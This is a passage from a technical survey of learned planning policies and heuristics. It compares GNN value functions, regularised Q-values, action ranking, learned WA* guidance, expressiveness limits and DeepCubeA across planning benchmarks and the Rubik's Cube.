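with at least as many sandwiches as children. An instance with 15 objects could have one child, one tray and eight sandwiches, or two children, two trays and four sandwiches. Serving two children takes more steps than serving one, so even instances of equal size can differ in depth. Gros and colleagues compute all valid combinations for a given size and draw from them at random.

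Gros and colleagues run the policy on random instances until they are 90% confident that the measured coverage is within five percentage points of the true value. By the usual formula for such intervals, that takes about 270 instances if the policy solves half of them and about 100 if it solves 90%. Then they add one object and repeat the process. The evaluation ends when coverage falls below 30% at two sizes in a row, and the largest size before that is the policy's "Scale". A Scale of 59 means that the policy still solved about 30% of instances or more at 59 objects. They also report the sum of the coverages at all sizes up to that point, which distinguishes a policy that stays near 100% for most of the range from one that declines early.

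The policy can take at most three times the average length of the optimal plans for the largest training instances, plus one step per object. In Blocksworld the limit is 120 + n steps for n blocks, which implies that optimal plans for 14 blocks averaged 40 steps, or nearly three steps per block. If that ratio holds for larger instances, even a perfect policy would start to fail at about 65 blocks, where the shortest plan exceeds the limit. High Scale values in Blocksworld therefore probably reflect the step limit as much as the policy.

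### Three policies from one training run

Training a network takes many passes over the data, and the version of the network after each pass is called a checkpoint. Researchers usually keep the checkpoint that does best on a separate validation set. Gros and colleagues trained for 100 passes and compared three ways of choosing a checkpoint.

One way to choose a checkpoint was to take the one with the lowest prediction error on 12 fixed instances slightly larger than the training instances (15 to 17 blocks, after training on 7 to 14). Another was to run the policy on fixed instances of those sizes and take the checkpoint with the highest coverage. The paper's own method, dynamic validation, also runs the policy, but on increasingly large instances. It generates ten instances of each size, stops when coverage drops below 30%, and scores the checkpoint by the sum of its coverage across sizes.

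| Domain | Objects in training | Scale, chosen by loss | Scale, chosen by fixed coverage | Scale, chosen dynamically |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 7–14 | 56 | 24 | 59 |
| Ferry | 8–15 | 107 | 57 | 148 |
| Gripper | 8–15 | 40 | 27 | 74 |
| Transport | 8–15 | 23 | 37 | 67 |
| Rovers | 10–17 | 15 | 27 | 32 |
| Logistics | 8–15 | 13 | 15 | 29 |
| Visitall | 4–49 | 64 | 196 | 484 |

The three policies in each row come from the same training run, with the same network, data and optimal plans. In Visitall, where an agent must visit the cells of a grid, one checkpoint handled an 8×8 grid and another a 22×22 grid. The Ferry figure of 148 is a lower bound because Gros and colleagues stopped that evaluation while coverage was still above the threshold.

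As with counting edges in a graph, training does not favour the function that extrapolates, so a single published number for how far a method generalises may depend heavily on which checkpoint its developers happened to keep.

Neither fixed method was reliable. Selecting by coverage on the fixed set gave the worst Blocksworld policy, perhaps because the set's dozen slightly larger instances soon become too easy. The training procedure replaces its selected checkpoint only when a later one scores higher, which can't happen once a checkpoint solves every instance. Selecting by prediction error worked well in Blocksworld and badly in Transport. In Logistics and Rovers, the policies with the lowest error fell below 30% coverage at sizes within the training range.

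Policies with similar Scales can still differ in coverage. The Blocksworld policies with Scales of 56 and 59 had summed coverages of 45.4 and 52.3, or averages of about 81% and 89%.

Dynamic validation gave the best Scale in all nine domains tested, but it makes the test less of an extrapolation because the largest validation instances were often about as large as the largest ones in the final evaluation. The weights are learned from small instances only, but the checkpoint is chosen using large ones. This requires an instance generator and a simulator but no optimal plans. Dynamic validation took about eight times as long as fixed coverage validation, but the extra time is needed only during training. It cannot improve a run in which no checkpoint extrapolates. Gros and colleagues left out Floortile, a domain about robots painting floor tiles, because none of their networks could solve a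 single instance.

### Q-values that fit the plans and fail to choose

Some of the same researchers tried Q-values, which take less computation than state values, especially when larger instances offer more actions. In *Per-Domain Generalizing Policies: On Learning Efficient and Robust Q-Value Functions*, Müller, Oster and colleagues (2026) found that average running times were between 4 and 18 times higher with state values, depending on the network. But when they trained Q-values on optimal plans in the ordinary way, the policies did badly.

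The training error did not reveal the problem. The predicted costs of the actions the planner had taken were off by only 0.54 steps on average across ten domains. But the Q-values of the other actions differed from those of the planner's actions by only 0.71 on average, so the policy was choosing almost at random.

The three-block example shows how this happens. Suppose C is on the table and the arm holds B. Three steps remain, so if the planner puts B on the table, that action gets the label 3. The plan contains no label for putting B on A or on C. A network that outputs 3 for all three actions therefore has no training error, although putting B back on A costs 5. It has learned the distance to the goal from that state, but not how the actions differ. A state-value network is less able to rely on this shortcut, because consecutive states on a plan have different labels and the network must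 give them different values.

Müller and colleagues' remedy is a regularisation term, an extra penalty during training. Let h*(s) be the exact distance from state s to the goal and a* the planner's action. The penalty is

Ω(s, a*) = Σ max(0, h*(s) + 1 − Q(s, a)),

summed over all applicable actions a other than a*. It is zero once every alternative costs at least one step more than the planner's action. In the example the required minimum is 4, so a network that outputs 3 for everything pays a penalty of 2.

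The term can also make Q-values wrong. Putting B on C also leads to the goal in three steps, since A can then go on B, but the penalty raises its Q-value from the correct 3 to 4. This doesn't harm greedy execution, which needs only one good action to be ranked first. A second version of the term uses LM-cut to raise the minimum Q-value for actions it can show to be worse, and assigns a very high value to actions it recognises as dead ends.

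With the simpler version, the average gap between the planner's actions and the rest grew from 0.71 to 4.69. The error on the planner's own actions rose a little, from 0.54 to 0.70, so anyone comparing the two networks by that error would have kept the wrong one. The effect on Scale was large:

| Domain | Objects in training | State values | Plain Q-values | Regularised Q-values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
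| Blocksworld | 2–16 | 52 | 5 | 54 |
| Floortile | 7–18 | 8 | 8 | 60 |
| Rovers | 10–26 | 53 | 36 | 100 |
| Transport | 6–38 | 72 | 46 | 100 |
| Logistics | 6–40 | 47 | 50 | 100 |

The evaluation stopped at 100 objects in these domains, so the limits of the last three policies are unknown. The 8 in Floortile effectively means zero, because the summed coverage there was 0 and the evaluation ended immediately. Plain Q-values in Blocksworld failed from six blocks on, well inside the training range. That policy never learned to choose actions at any size, so we can learn little about depth from its failure.

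The comparison with state values is more informative about transfer. In Logistics, the state-value policy stopped only seven objects beyond its training data, while the regularised policy reached the cap. These runs had a step limit but no time limit, so the difference comes from better choices, not speed. One likely reason is that the state-value network had no labels for states just off the plans. This would matter a great deal in Floortile, where a robot cannot move onto a painted tile and can cut itself off from tiles it still has to paint. Like a ranking loss, the penalty trains the network to rank every action off the plan below the planner's choice.

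Müller and colleagues also ran the policies on test sets from the 2023 competition, with one minute and 8 GB per instance. Averaged over seven domains, the state-value policy solved 27.0% of instances, the regularised Q-values with the LM-cut version 59.7%, and with the simpler version 57.9%. LAMA-first, a conventional planner that searches with heuristics computed from the problem description and stops at its first plan, solved 54.9%. Results varied widely by domain. The learned policy with LM-cut solved more instances than LAMA-first in Blocksworld (78.9% against 56.7%) and Floortile (37.8% against 16.9%), but fewer in Rovers (37.8% against 57.8%) and Satellite (66.7% against 85.6%). The one-minute limit also suits a policy that never searches, and LAMA-first might gain more from a longer limit.

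The competition results support the suspicion about step limits. In the Scale evaluation, Müller and colleagues allowed 100 + n steps for n blocks. The shortest plans need nearly three steps per block, so they would exceed that limit at about 54 blocks, and the state-value and regularised policies stopped at 52 and 54. The competition's Blocksworld instances go up to 488 blocks and had no step limit of this kind. The regularised policy's solutions there averaged 233 steps, so it could evidently continue well beyond the 154 steps that the Scale evaluation allowed at 54 blocks.

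### Ranking actions instead of estimating distances

*Graph Neural Network Based Action Ranking for Planning* (Mangannavar, Lee and colleagues, 2024) presents GABAR, a policy that does not estimate distances to the goal. Its GNN takes as input a graph that includes the available actions, and a second network picks an action template and then the objects to fill it, one at a time. The policy is trained only to rank the planner's action first. The graph also has a global node that exchanges information with all other parts in every round of message passing, so that large instances do not need more rounds than small ones.

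Mangannavar and colleagues trained on small instances of eight domains (6 to 9 blocks in Blocksworld) and tested on three bands of larger ones (11–20, 21–30 and 31–40 blocks), with 100 instances per band and 1,000 steps per instance. They compared GABAR with Action Schema Networks, with a value function by Ståhlberg and colleagues, and with a version of GABAR that learns a value function from the same graph. Average coverage was:

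| Policy | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GABAR | 95.5% | 92.2% | 89.2% |
| Action Schema Networks | 76.0% | 65.4% | 48.5% |
| Value function (Ståhlberg and colleagues) | 79.1% | 28.5% | 6.5% |
| GABAR with a value function | 40.2% | 27.8% | 12.1% |

The value function of Ståhlberg and colleagues did better than Action Schema Networks on the easy band but collapsed on the hard one, so testing only the easy band would have given the wrong impression of which transfers better to larger instances. Mangannavar and colleagues attribute this to the need for a value function to be consistent across all states, whereas a ranking only has to order the actions within each state correctly. Training penalises any state whose value differs from one plus the lowest value among its successors, and this consistency gets harder to maintain as instances grow.

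The advantage of ranking is probably real, since it agrees with what Müller and colleagues found, but these figures may exaggerate it. GABAR with a value function solved only 40.2% of the easy instances, about half as many as the value function of Ståhlberg and colleagues, so it may have trained badly. Value functions can also solve larger instances than the table suggests. In Blocksworld, the value function in this comparison solved 10% of instances with 31 to 40 blocks, whereas the value-function policy that Gros and colleagues chose by dynamic validation still solved more than 30% at 59 blocks. Their policy trained on up to 14 blocks instead of 9, which may explain part of the difference, and the choice of checkpoint may explain some of the rest.

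Other parts of GABAR mattered as much as the ranking. Removing the global node cut coverage on the hard band from 89.2% to 42.5%, which is consistent with the idea that a fixed number of message-passing rounds is too few for large instances. Removing the available actions from the graph cut coverage to 7.4%.

### Predicting the next state

A policy can also learn to predict the next state in a plan instead of the next action. *On Sample-Efficient Generalized Planning via Learned Transition Models* (Gupta, Pallagani and colleagues, 2026) represents each state as a list of how often each local pattern of objects and facts occurs. The list has the same length for any number of objects. A model predicts the list for the next state. The program then generates every state that one action can reach under the domain's rules and moves to the one closest to the prediction, so the chosen action is always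 possible, though it may be a bad one.

In Blocksworld, Gupta and colleagues trained on nine instances with 4 to 7 blocks and tested on 20 instances with 9 to 17 blocks. Their best model solved 50%. The strongest competitor, a transformer that predicts actions directly and is built to ignore object names, solved 13%, and two older transformer planners solved none. In Visitall, after training on grids of up to 16 cells and testing on grids of 24 to 121, their best model solved 100% and the competing transformer 64%. In Gripper, the competing transformer did better, solving 79% to their best model's 42%.

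Predicting the change in the counts instead of the new counts raised coverage from 25% to 50% in Blocksworld and from 15% to 100% in Visitall, the best results in both domains. A single action alters only a few facts, so most of the changes are zero. The state description mattered even more, since every model scored zero on the larger Blocksworld instances when each object had a fixed slot.

These results show transfer from very little training data, but only over a short range of sizes. Seventeen blocks is far below the sizes the GNN policies solved, and half of 20 instances is only ten. One limit may be the list of patterns, which contains only those that occurred in training, so the description of a larger instance omits any new ones. In Logistics, every learned model in the comparison failed on all the larger instances. These were also hard for a conventional optimal planner, which solved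 26% of them in one minute each.

### One policy for several domains

Each policy described so far works in only one domain, because its weights are tied to that domain's facts and actions. *GADAR* (Mangannavar, Dugar and Tadepalli, 2026) removes that tie by giving the network a description of the domain as an input. The description identifies each kind of fact by the actions that require, produce or destroy it, rather than by name. Picking up a ball in Gripper and letting a passenger board the lift in Miconic then look alike, since each makes a later drop-off possible.

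Trained on seven domains at once, GADAR solved 58.3% of test instances from its training domains on average, against 59.3% for separate single-domain versions. Mangannavar, Dugar and Tadepalli then left out each of eight domains in turn and tested GADAR on the missing one, without further training. This changes the kind of problem, and they also varied its size:

| Held-out domain | Small instances | Large test instances |
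|---|---|---|
| GADAR | 36.2% | 22.6% |
| Random actions | 28.9% | 3.3% |

GADAR solves a smaller share of the large instances than of the small ones, but its lead over random actions grows from 7 to 19 percentage points. Random actions solve few of the large instances but many of the small ones, including 99.7% in Visitall, so coverage on the small instances is weak evidence that the policy learned anything. Most of GADAR's lead on the large instances comes from a few domains. It solved 68% of these instances in Visitall and 29% in Spanner, where random actions solved 14%, but only 6% in Gripper and 4% in Logistics.

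The network needed explicit links from each action that produces a fact to the actions that require that fact. Without these links and some related information about the goal, coverage on the large instances was 0.6%, even though the network still received the full description of the domain.

In Logistics, the problem description seems to cause the failures. Loading a truck and loading an aeroplane have the same structure, so a network that ignores names may be unable to tell them apart, although usually only one is useful. GADAR, which ignores names, solved 2.7% of large Logistics instances even when its training domains included Logistics, and a version that kept the names solved 18.6%. GABAR, which also keeps names and trains on Logistics alone, solved 71% of the instances in its hardest band.

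## Planning: the same learned values inside a search

Aichmüller and colleagues ran the same trained network both greedily and inside WA* on the 2023 competition benchmark. In eight of ten domains, the search solved fewer instances than the greedy policy, even though a search can follow the policy's choices and also abandon a bad one.

### Learning from the system's own searches

Their system, which learns from its own WA* searches, has 70 small training instances per domain and 30 more for validation.

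The frontier holds pairs of a state s and an action a. Each step earns −1, so the search expands the pair with the highest score

f(s, a) = g(s) + 2·Q(s, a),

where g is minus the number of steps taken so far and Q is the network's estimate of the return still to come. Expanding a pair means carrying out the action and adding every action available in the new state to the frontier. During training, a search ends when it reaches the goal or after 60 seconds.

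The network is a GNN whose input graph has an extra object for each available action, linked to the objects the action involves. This lets messages pass between competing actions.

A replay buffer stores the pairs that the search has expanded, and training draws batches from it. The usual target for a pair is −1 plus the highest Q-value in the next state. If the next state has no available actions, the target is a fixed penalty instead. If the pair lies on a plan that the search found, the rest of that plan gives a lower bound R on the true value, and the target becomes

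y = max(R, −1 + max Q(s′, a′)).

If the plan needs eight more steps from this point, R = −8. If the network's estimate implies −11, the target rises to −8, because an eight-step plan exists. If the estimate implies −6, the target stays at −6, because there may be a shorter plan. The bound therefore corrects only pessimistic values, although optimistic ones mislead a search more. Removing the bound still cut average greedy coverage in Spanner from 97% to 36%, but it hardly changed coverage in Blocksworld.

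To choose the next instance, the system sorts the training set into three pools: unsolved, solved without wasted expansions, and solved with some waste. It draws most often from the last pool, where there is most to learn, and least often from the unsolved pool. By the end of training, the search expanded few or no states outside its plans on most training instances.

### One network, two results

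The test instances are far larger than the training instances, and Blocksworld's jump from 29 to 488 blocks is not the most extreme. In Ferry the largest instance grows from 25 objects to 1,461, and the longest example plan from 51 steps to 3,895. Coverage on the 90 test instances per domain was:

| Domain | Greedy execution | WA* with the same network | LAMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 100% | 79% | 61% |
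| Spanner | 100% | 27% | 33% |
| Miconic | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Ferry | 87% | 77% | 78% |
| Transport | 73% | 57% | 77% |
| Satellite | 61% | 33% | 100% |
| Childsnack | 41% | 29% | 40% |
| Rovers | 24% | 11% | 79% |
| Floortile | 20% | 28% | 13% |
| Sokoban | 14% | 32% | 44% |

On average, greedy execution solved 62% of the instances and WA* 47%. Greedy execution did about as well as the conventional planner LAMA.

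These figures come from the training run, out of five, that did best on the validation instances. Over all five runs, greedy coverage in Blocksworld averaged 83%, with a standard deviation of 24 percentage points, and WA* averaged 72%, so the gap there is less certain than it looks in the table. The gap is clearer in Ferry, where greedy averaged 92% and WA* 67%. In Transport, the chosen run reached 73%, below the five-run average of 85%, which again shows that results on small validation instances poorly predict performance on large ones.

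### Why the search did worse

In Blocksworld, greedy execution with the same weights solved every instance, so the network evidently ranked suitable actions first. WA* would have solved them too if it had kept following the top-ranked action from the newest state, so it must have gone back to older alternatives and run out of time or expansions.

Aichmüller and colleagues give two reasons. First, large instances have enormous branching factors, so the frontier fills with alternatives, any of which may be overvalued. Second, the network is much better at ranking the actions within one state than at comparing distant states. It scores competing actions together in one graph, which helps it choose among them, but nothing in this design keeps the scores of different states on the same scale. In describing GADAR, Mangannavar and colleagues draw a similar distinction between heuristics, whose graph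 has to support only a single number, and policies, whose graph must show which actions are applicable and why.

WA* can go wrong even if the network ranks the actions correctly in every state. Each step lowers g by 1, so with a weight of 2 the Q-value has to rise by at least 0.5 per step of progress to keep the score from falling. Suppose a network trained on plans of about 100 steps compresses longer distances, so a correct action 1,000 steps from the goal raises the Q-value by only 0.4. Each correct step then changes the score by −1 + 0.8 = −0.2. After a few steps the older alternatives score higher, and the search returns to them. Greedy execution compares only actions in the same state, where g is equal, so the compression does no harm.

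Greedy best-first search ignores g and would avoid this problem, but Aichmüller and colleagues report its results only for puzzles. We therefore can't use their competition results to separate the effect of g from that of badly ordered states.

The expansion counts show that the learned heuristic failed in different ways across domains. Aichmüller and colleagues also ran WA* with the FF heuristic, a conventional estimate that ignores the facts an action makes false, and compared the two on the instances that both solved, which are mostly small. In Blocksworld the learned heuristic needed 29 expansions for plans of 29 steps on average, and in Ferry 110 for 110, so its guidance was nearly perfect on these instances and must have deteriorated on larger ones. In Satellite it needed 234 expansions for 18 steps, and in Spanner 981 for 14, so in these two domains it misjudged states even when plans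 were short.

In the Spanner domain, a worker walks along a one-way path, collecting spanners to tighten nuts at the far end, and cannot return for one left behind. Picking up every spanner takes more steps than necessary but works on a path of any length, and Aichmüller and colleagues think their greedy policy learned something like this strategy. A search that favours short plans probably uses its budget on states where the worker has skipped spanners and looks closer to the goal. LAMA and the FF heuristic did little better, at 33% each.

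The limit of 10,000 expansions also puts the search at a disadvantage on deep instances, because a plan takes at least one expansion per step. The longest Blocksworld example plan has 1,786 steps, so the limit allows 5.6 expansions per step. The longest Ferry example plan has 3,895 steps, which allows 2.6. The longest in Sokoban has 10,546 steps, so the search could not complete it even with perfect guidance. The Sokoban instances that WA* did solve had plans of 30 steps on average, which leaves over 300 expansions per step to recover from mistakes.

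When the search failed, it usually hit the one-hour limit per instance before reaching 10,000 expansions, because each expansion requires running the network on a large graph. To use all 10,000 within the hour, it would have to complete each in 0.36 seconds on average. Part of the loss is therefore due to computing speed, and a faster network or a longer time limit might recover some of it.

Other searches with learned guidance did better on these instances. Distincter, a system that combines greedy best-first search with a GNN and prunes states it classifies as symmetric, solved 98% of the Blocksworld instances and all of the Spanner ones. It leaves g out of the score and uses a shallow, fast network, and either choice may have helped.

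### Where the search helped

In Sokoban and Floortile, the two domains where WA* did better, greedy execution can make mistakes that it cannot undo. Search helped even more on puzzles of a fixed size. On 10×10 Sokoban boards with four boxes, greedy execution solved 681 of 1,000 instances and WA* solved all of them. On The Witness, a puzzle about drawing a line through a 5×5 grid, greedy execution solved 667 of 1,000 and WA* again solved all of them. Test instances were about as large as training instances, so the network's values were probably still comparable across states. The limit was also ten times higher, at 100,000 expansions or five hours.

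The comparison reported earlier for Sokoban, 207 expansions against 3,298 for an older WA* system, exaggerates the new system's advantage. The older system expands 32 nodes at a time, which raises its count. With the same batch size, the new system needed 972 expansions.

PushWorld tests a change in the shape of instances more than in their depth. On Level 0, the kind of instance used in training, greedy execution solved 93 of 200 instances and WA* solved all 200. On the hand-designed Level 1, greedy execution solved 5 of 63, WA* solved 48, and LAMA solved 60. LAMA expanded about 30 times as many states as the learned search, but it took 41 seconds on average, while the learned search took 576.

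The ranking of actions transferred well from small Blocksworld instances to large ones but badly to new shapes in PushWorld. WA* could recover from many wrong choices in PushWorld, where its plans averaged 26 steps and it had up to 100,000 expansions to find them. In Blocksworld it could tolerate few wrong choices.

### Training with Monte Carlo tree search instead

Aichmüller and colleagues also trained the same kind of network with AlphaZero's method. During training, MCTS chose each step and a policy learned to copy its choices. At test time the policy ran greedily and solved 73% of instances in Spanner, 31% in Blocksworld, 28% in Miconic, 19% in Ferry and none in the other six domains.

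They conclude that MCTS is poorly suited to this kind of learning, but they do not rule out better results with more simulations, a faster implementation and recent improvements to AlphaZero. Many runs failed even on some validation instances, which are the same kind as the training instances. The poor test results are therefore better evidence of how well the method learned small instances than of how its guidance transfers to large ones.

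### What message passing cannot distinguish

Rovers and Satellite stand out in the table because LAMA outperforms every learned method there. Aichmüller and colleagues attribute this to a limit on what a GNN can compute, however much it is trained.

*WLPlan* (Chen, 2024) describes the Weisfeiler-Leman test, which makes the limit precise. Every node of a graph starts with a colour that depends only on its own properties. In each round, every node gets a new colour determined by its old one, the colour of each neighbour, and the relation that links it to that neighbour. If two graphs end up with the same number of nodes of each colour, no ordinary message-passing GNN can give them different values.

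In the Satellite domain, a satellite has to point an instrument at a calibration target, calibrate it, then turn and take an image. In an example problem, satellites A and B each have one instrument switched on. A's instrument calibrates on star 1 and B's on star 2, and either satellite could take the one image required.

- If A points at star 1 and B at star 2, the right action is to calibrate, and the shortest plan has three steps.
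- If A points at star 2 and B at star 1, a satellite has to turn first, and the shortest plan has four steps.

The test cannot distinguish these two states. In both, each satellite carries one instrument and points at one star, each instrument has one target, and each star is the target of one instrument and has one satellite pointing at it. The states differ only in whether the satellite pointing at an instrument's target is the one carrying that instrument. The test misses this difference because colours do not record which satellite a path through these relations started from.

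Logicians describe the same limit as two-variable counting logic, in which a formula can count objects but may use only two variable names. A formula needs three to say that satellite x carries an instrument y with target z and that x points at z.

Drexler, Ståhlberg and colleagues (2024), in *Symmetries and Expressive Requirements for Learning General Policies*, searched for such pairs in 18 sets of planning instances, checking every reachable state of many small ones. In a Logistics example, two trucks in different cities each hold one package. In one state, both packages are in their destination cities and only need unloading, which takes two steps. In the other, the packages are swapped, and the shortest plan has eight steps. The Weisfeiler-Leman test gives both states the same colours. The search found no conflicts in 11 of the 18 sets.

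Conflicts also depend on what the graph contains. When Drexler and colleagues marked each goal as achieved or not, the number of pairs with different distances but equal colours fell from 36 to 0 in Ferry and from 4,226 to 762 in Satellite. Listing the available actions, as the network of Aichmüller and colleagues does, would also separate the two satellite states above, because "calibrate" is available in only one of them, but not the Logistics pair, because unloading is available in both states.

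### The number of rounds on a larger instance

The fixed number of message rounds is a separate limit. Suppose a truck is on a long, uniform road, 80 junctions from the only package, and the network has 30 rounds. No junction is close enough to both to receive information about them. If the truck moves one junction closer, the network's output stays the same, so its values don't favour driving towards the package. The same network could work perfectly on a road of ten junctions.

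Ståhlberg and colleagues describe the information a policy needs with formulas that measure distances up to a fixed bound. They note that optimal plans have no maximum length in Blocksworld, Transport, Rovers or Visitall, so any fixed bound will be too small for some instance. More rounds would solve this problem, but no number of rounds would distinguish the two satellites.

The colours themselves can also serve as a heuristic. Chen's software counts how often each colour occurs in a state and feeds the counts to a simple model, such as a weighted sum. Like the pattern lists of Gupta and colleagues, these counts leave out anything that did not occur in training. In the Childsnack training set, for example, at most one child is allergic to gluten, while test instances can have any number.

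Even so, heuristics of this kind solved 506 of the 900 competition instances with greedy best-first search, while a GNN heuristic solved 413 and LAMA solved 557. Gupta and colleagues report that these heuristics match or exceed GNNs with orders of magnitude less computation. These heuristics cannot distinguish more states than the Weisfeiler-Leman test does, so the GNN must have fallen short for reasons other than its ability to distinguish states, such as speed or what it learned.

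### Does this explain Rovers and Satellite?

The evidence that these two domains exceed the limit is mixed. Drexler and colleagues found conflicts in Satellite but none in Rovers, among 39 million reachable states. They suspect their Rovers instances were too simple, because the domain has a three-object relation that specifies which rover can travel between which two places. Horčík and Šír independently sampled states from larger instances and found conflicts in Rovers but none in Satellite. Chen tested states from the competition's training plans and found that two rounds of colouring separated all states with different distances in both domains. The same test left 68 unseparated pairs in Spanner, where greedy execution solved every instance.

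A conflict stops the network from representing exact distances, but the policy may still reach the goal by a longer route. Drexler and colleagues also found conflicts in Blocksworld, where GNN policies do very well.

Better training helped without a more expressive network. Müller and colleagues used a similar relational GNN. In Satellite, the state-value policy stopped at 50 objects, while the policy with regularised Q-values reached the cap of 100. The Q-value policy also reached the cap in Rovers, and its total coverage across all sizes implies that it solved roughly 70% of instances in each domain. It still solved fewer of the larger competition instances than LAMA-first.

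The Weisfeiler-Leman limit does not apply to the FF heuristic, yet with the same WA* and the same limit of 10,000 expansions, FF solved only 31% of the Rovers instances, compared with 24% for the greedy learned policy and 79% for LAMA. In Satellite, FF solved 67% and the greedy policy 61%. Much of LAMA's lead therefore seems to come from the rest of its search, including more expansions. Limited expressiveness probably hurts the learned methods somewhat in both domains, but it does not account for the whole gap.

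### Networks beyond two-variable logic

A network can gain the missing expressiveness by keeping a vector for every triple of objects, but 50 objects make 125,000 triples. *Learning More Expressive General Policies for Classical Planning Domains* (Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner, 2024) uses pairs instead. It changes only the network's input, adding artificial facts that link the pairs (x, y), (y, z) and (x, z) whenever x and y occur together in a fact and so do y and z. In the satellite example, the pair of a satellite and a star then receives information through the instrument and can combine it with where the satellite points.

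One example of the gain is a robot in a small grid with blocked cells, where the objects are rows and columns instead of cells. An ordinary GNN can estimate only the distance the robot would travel if no cells were blocked, and it solved 60% of the test instances. With the extra facts, it solved all of them.

In Logistics, after training on 2 to 5 cities and testing on 15 to 19, the ordinary network solved 10 of 20 instances and the extended one solved all 20. In Rovers, the number solved rose from 9 to 14, but a network with pairs and no linking facts also solved 14, which is one more reason to doubt that three-variable logic is the main obstacle there. In Vacuum, where cleaning robots have different routes, both networks solved every instance. The extended one took about 10 steps on average, while the ordinary one took 216, apparently because it reached the goal largely by wandering.

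More expressive networks do not always transfer better. In Gripper, the extra facts reduced coverage from 18 of 18 instances to 11, perhaps because so many messages slowed training. Edge Transformers, which have the full power of three-variable logic, solved none of the Logistics instances. Ståhlberg and colleagues suspect the cause is the attention mechanism, whose outputs depend on the number of objects and so take unfamiliar values on large instances. Pairs also take a lot of computation at competition scale, since 596 objects make about 355,000 of them.

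A remedy that takes less computation is to fill part of each object's initial vector with random numbers, so that two otherwise identical satellites start out different. Borelli, Gerevini and colleagues do this for half of each vector in a GNN that guides best-first search (*Learning Heuristic Functions with Graph Neural Networks for Numeric Planning*).

### Looking ahead by Iterated Width

A policy may not need to distinguish so many states if a small search handles the details. In *Efficient Lookahead Encoding and Abstracted Width for Learning General Policies*, Aichmüller, Ståhlberg and colleagues (2026) run such a search before every decision. The search, called Iterated Width or IW(1), explores outwards from the current state and keeps a new state only if it contains a fact that was false in every state generated before. It therefore keeps at most as many states as there are possible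 facts. The policy then jumps to one of these states, which may be many steps away, and repeats the search from there without backtracking.

In the satellite example, the network should now make the same two decisions from either state. It should jump first to a state with a calibrated instrument, then to one with the image taken. The lookahead determines whether the first jump includes a turn, so the network no longer has to tell the two starting states apart.

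Jumps also shorten the sequence of decisions. In Delivery, where an agent carries packages across a grid, delivering n packages takes 2n jumps regardless of the grid's size, so a larger grid lengthens the plan without adding decisions for the policy.

On the largest instances, even IW(1) keeps too many states. With 488 blocks there are 237,656 possible facts of the form "x is on y". The abstracted version replaces all but one of the objects in a fact with their types, so it checks only whether x is on some block and whether some block is on y, which leaves 976 cases. It does not abstract facts that occur in the goal. The system then encodes all the resulting states in one graph, representing each by its differences from the current state, and scores them in a single run.

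Coverage on the competition instances was:

| Domain (90 instances each) | One action at a time | Abstracted lookahead | LAMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 76 | 90 | 57 |
| Satellite | 51 | 88 | 90 |
| Rovers | 27 | 67 | 78 |
| Transport | 74 | 86 | 72 |
| Childsnack | 41 | 64 | 36 |
| Sokoban | 14 | 13 | 44 |
| Floortile | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| All ten domains | 519 | 668 | 586 |

The improvement was largest on the biggest instances. Among the 30 hardest in Satellite, the policy that chose single actions solved none and the lookahead policy solved 28. In Rovers, they solved 0 and 13.

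Lookahead was not enough by itself. The abstracted lookahead solved 457 of the 900 instances with an older encoding that processes each state separately, fewer than the 542 that the new encoding solved without lookahead.

The test favours the lookahead policy, which had an hour per instance instead of 15 minutes. It was also allowed 1,000 jumps, while the other policy was allowed 1,000 single actions, too few for some of the longest Blocksworld plans. The comparison with LAMA somewhat favours the learned policies, because their results are the best test scores among five checkpoints.

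Sokoban and Floortile remained largely unsolved. The lookahead policy solved only easy Sokoban instances because it commits to each jump and cannot recover after pushing a box into a corner. In Floortile, Aichmüller, Ståhlberg and colleagues blame the training method, which learns from failed attempts by treating whatever they achieved as the goal. This rarely teaches the exact sequences needed to avoid dead ends. The network trained on its own WA* searches did better on Floortile.

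## Rubik's Cube, sliding tiles and Sokoban: more depth at the same size

Planning benchmarks usually make plans longer by adding objects, which also enlarges the state and adds actions. On a Rubik's Cube only the depth varies, because the cube has the same stickers and the same 12 quarter turns whether it is one turn from solved or 26, the maximum. An ordinary network with a fixed-size input can therefore score every state, and if its guidance is worse on heavily scrambled cubes, the cause cannot be a larger state or new actions.

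The cube leaves little room for extrapolation, though, because a thoroughly scrambled one is typically about 21 turns from solved. Sliding tiles leave more room, since random instances of the 15-puzzle (a 4×4 board) need about 52 moves on average and the hardest need 80, while the 24-puzzle averages about 100.

### Walking backwards from the goal

Random turns almost never solve a cube. *Solving the Rubik's Cube Without Human Knowledge* (2018) points out that a system learning from random states might, in theory, never reach the goal and so never receive a learning signal. The usual workaround is to start from the solved cube and scramble it. Undoing a scramble of k turns in reverse order solves the cube, so the scrambled cube is at most k turns from solved.

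A scrambled Rubik's Cube can often be solved in far fewer turns than were used to scramble it, since the second of two random turns undoes the first with probability 1/12. Labelling a state with the number of random steps taken to reach it therefore tends to overstate its distance from the goal. Bettker, Minini and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Sample Generation Strategies for Learning Heuristic Functions in Classical Planning*, measured this overstatement on problems small enough to compute every true distance. On the 8-puzzle (a 3×3 board), random walks of up to 200 steps gave labels that averaged 96, for states that were on average 20 moves from the goal. Greedy best-first search expanded 174 states per instance with a network trained on these labels, compared with 85 when the network was trained on exact distances for the same states.

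A system can also use the walk only to produce states and get the labels another way. DeepCubeA, the best-known learned solver for the cube, computes the training target for a state s from the network's current values J for its neighbours s′:

J′(s) = min (1 + J(s′)).

Once the network gives the value 1 to cubes one turn from solved, a cube two turns from solved gets the target 2, even if its scramble had 20 turns. Correct values spread outwards from the goal in this way, as long as training includes the states in between.

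### DeepCubeA: transfer or coverage?

Agostinelli, McAleer and colleagues trained DeepCubeA on scrambles whose lengths were drawn uniformly from 1 to a maximum K (*Solving the Rubik's cube with deep reinforcement learning and search*, 2019). At test time it runs weighted A* and can expand thousands of nodes at once, because a graphics processor can score them in one batch. It solved all 1,000 test cubes. Of its solutions, 60.3% were the shortest possible, 36.4% were two turns too long and 3.3% were four turns too long.

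The test cubes were scrambled with 1,000 to 10,000 random turns, but any cube can be solved in at most 26. The training curves in the paper track cubes with up to 30 scrambling turns, so DeepCubeA's success on random cubes is mostly a result of covering the whole range of depths in training.

*Self-Supervision is All You Need for Solving Rubik's Cube* (2021) trains a network on scrambles of up to 26 turns. It argues that a network trained on shorter scrambles would not generalise to harder cubes, but does not test this.

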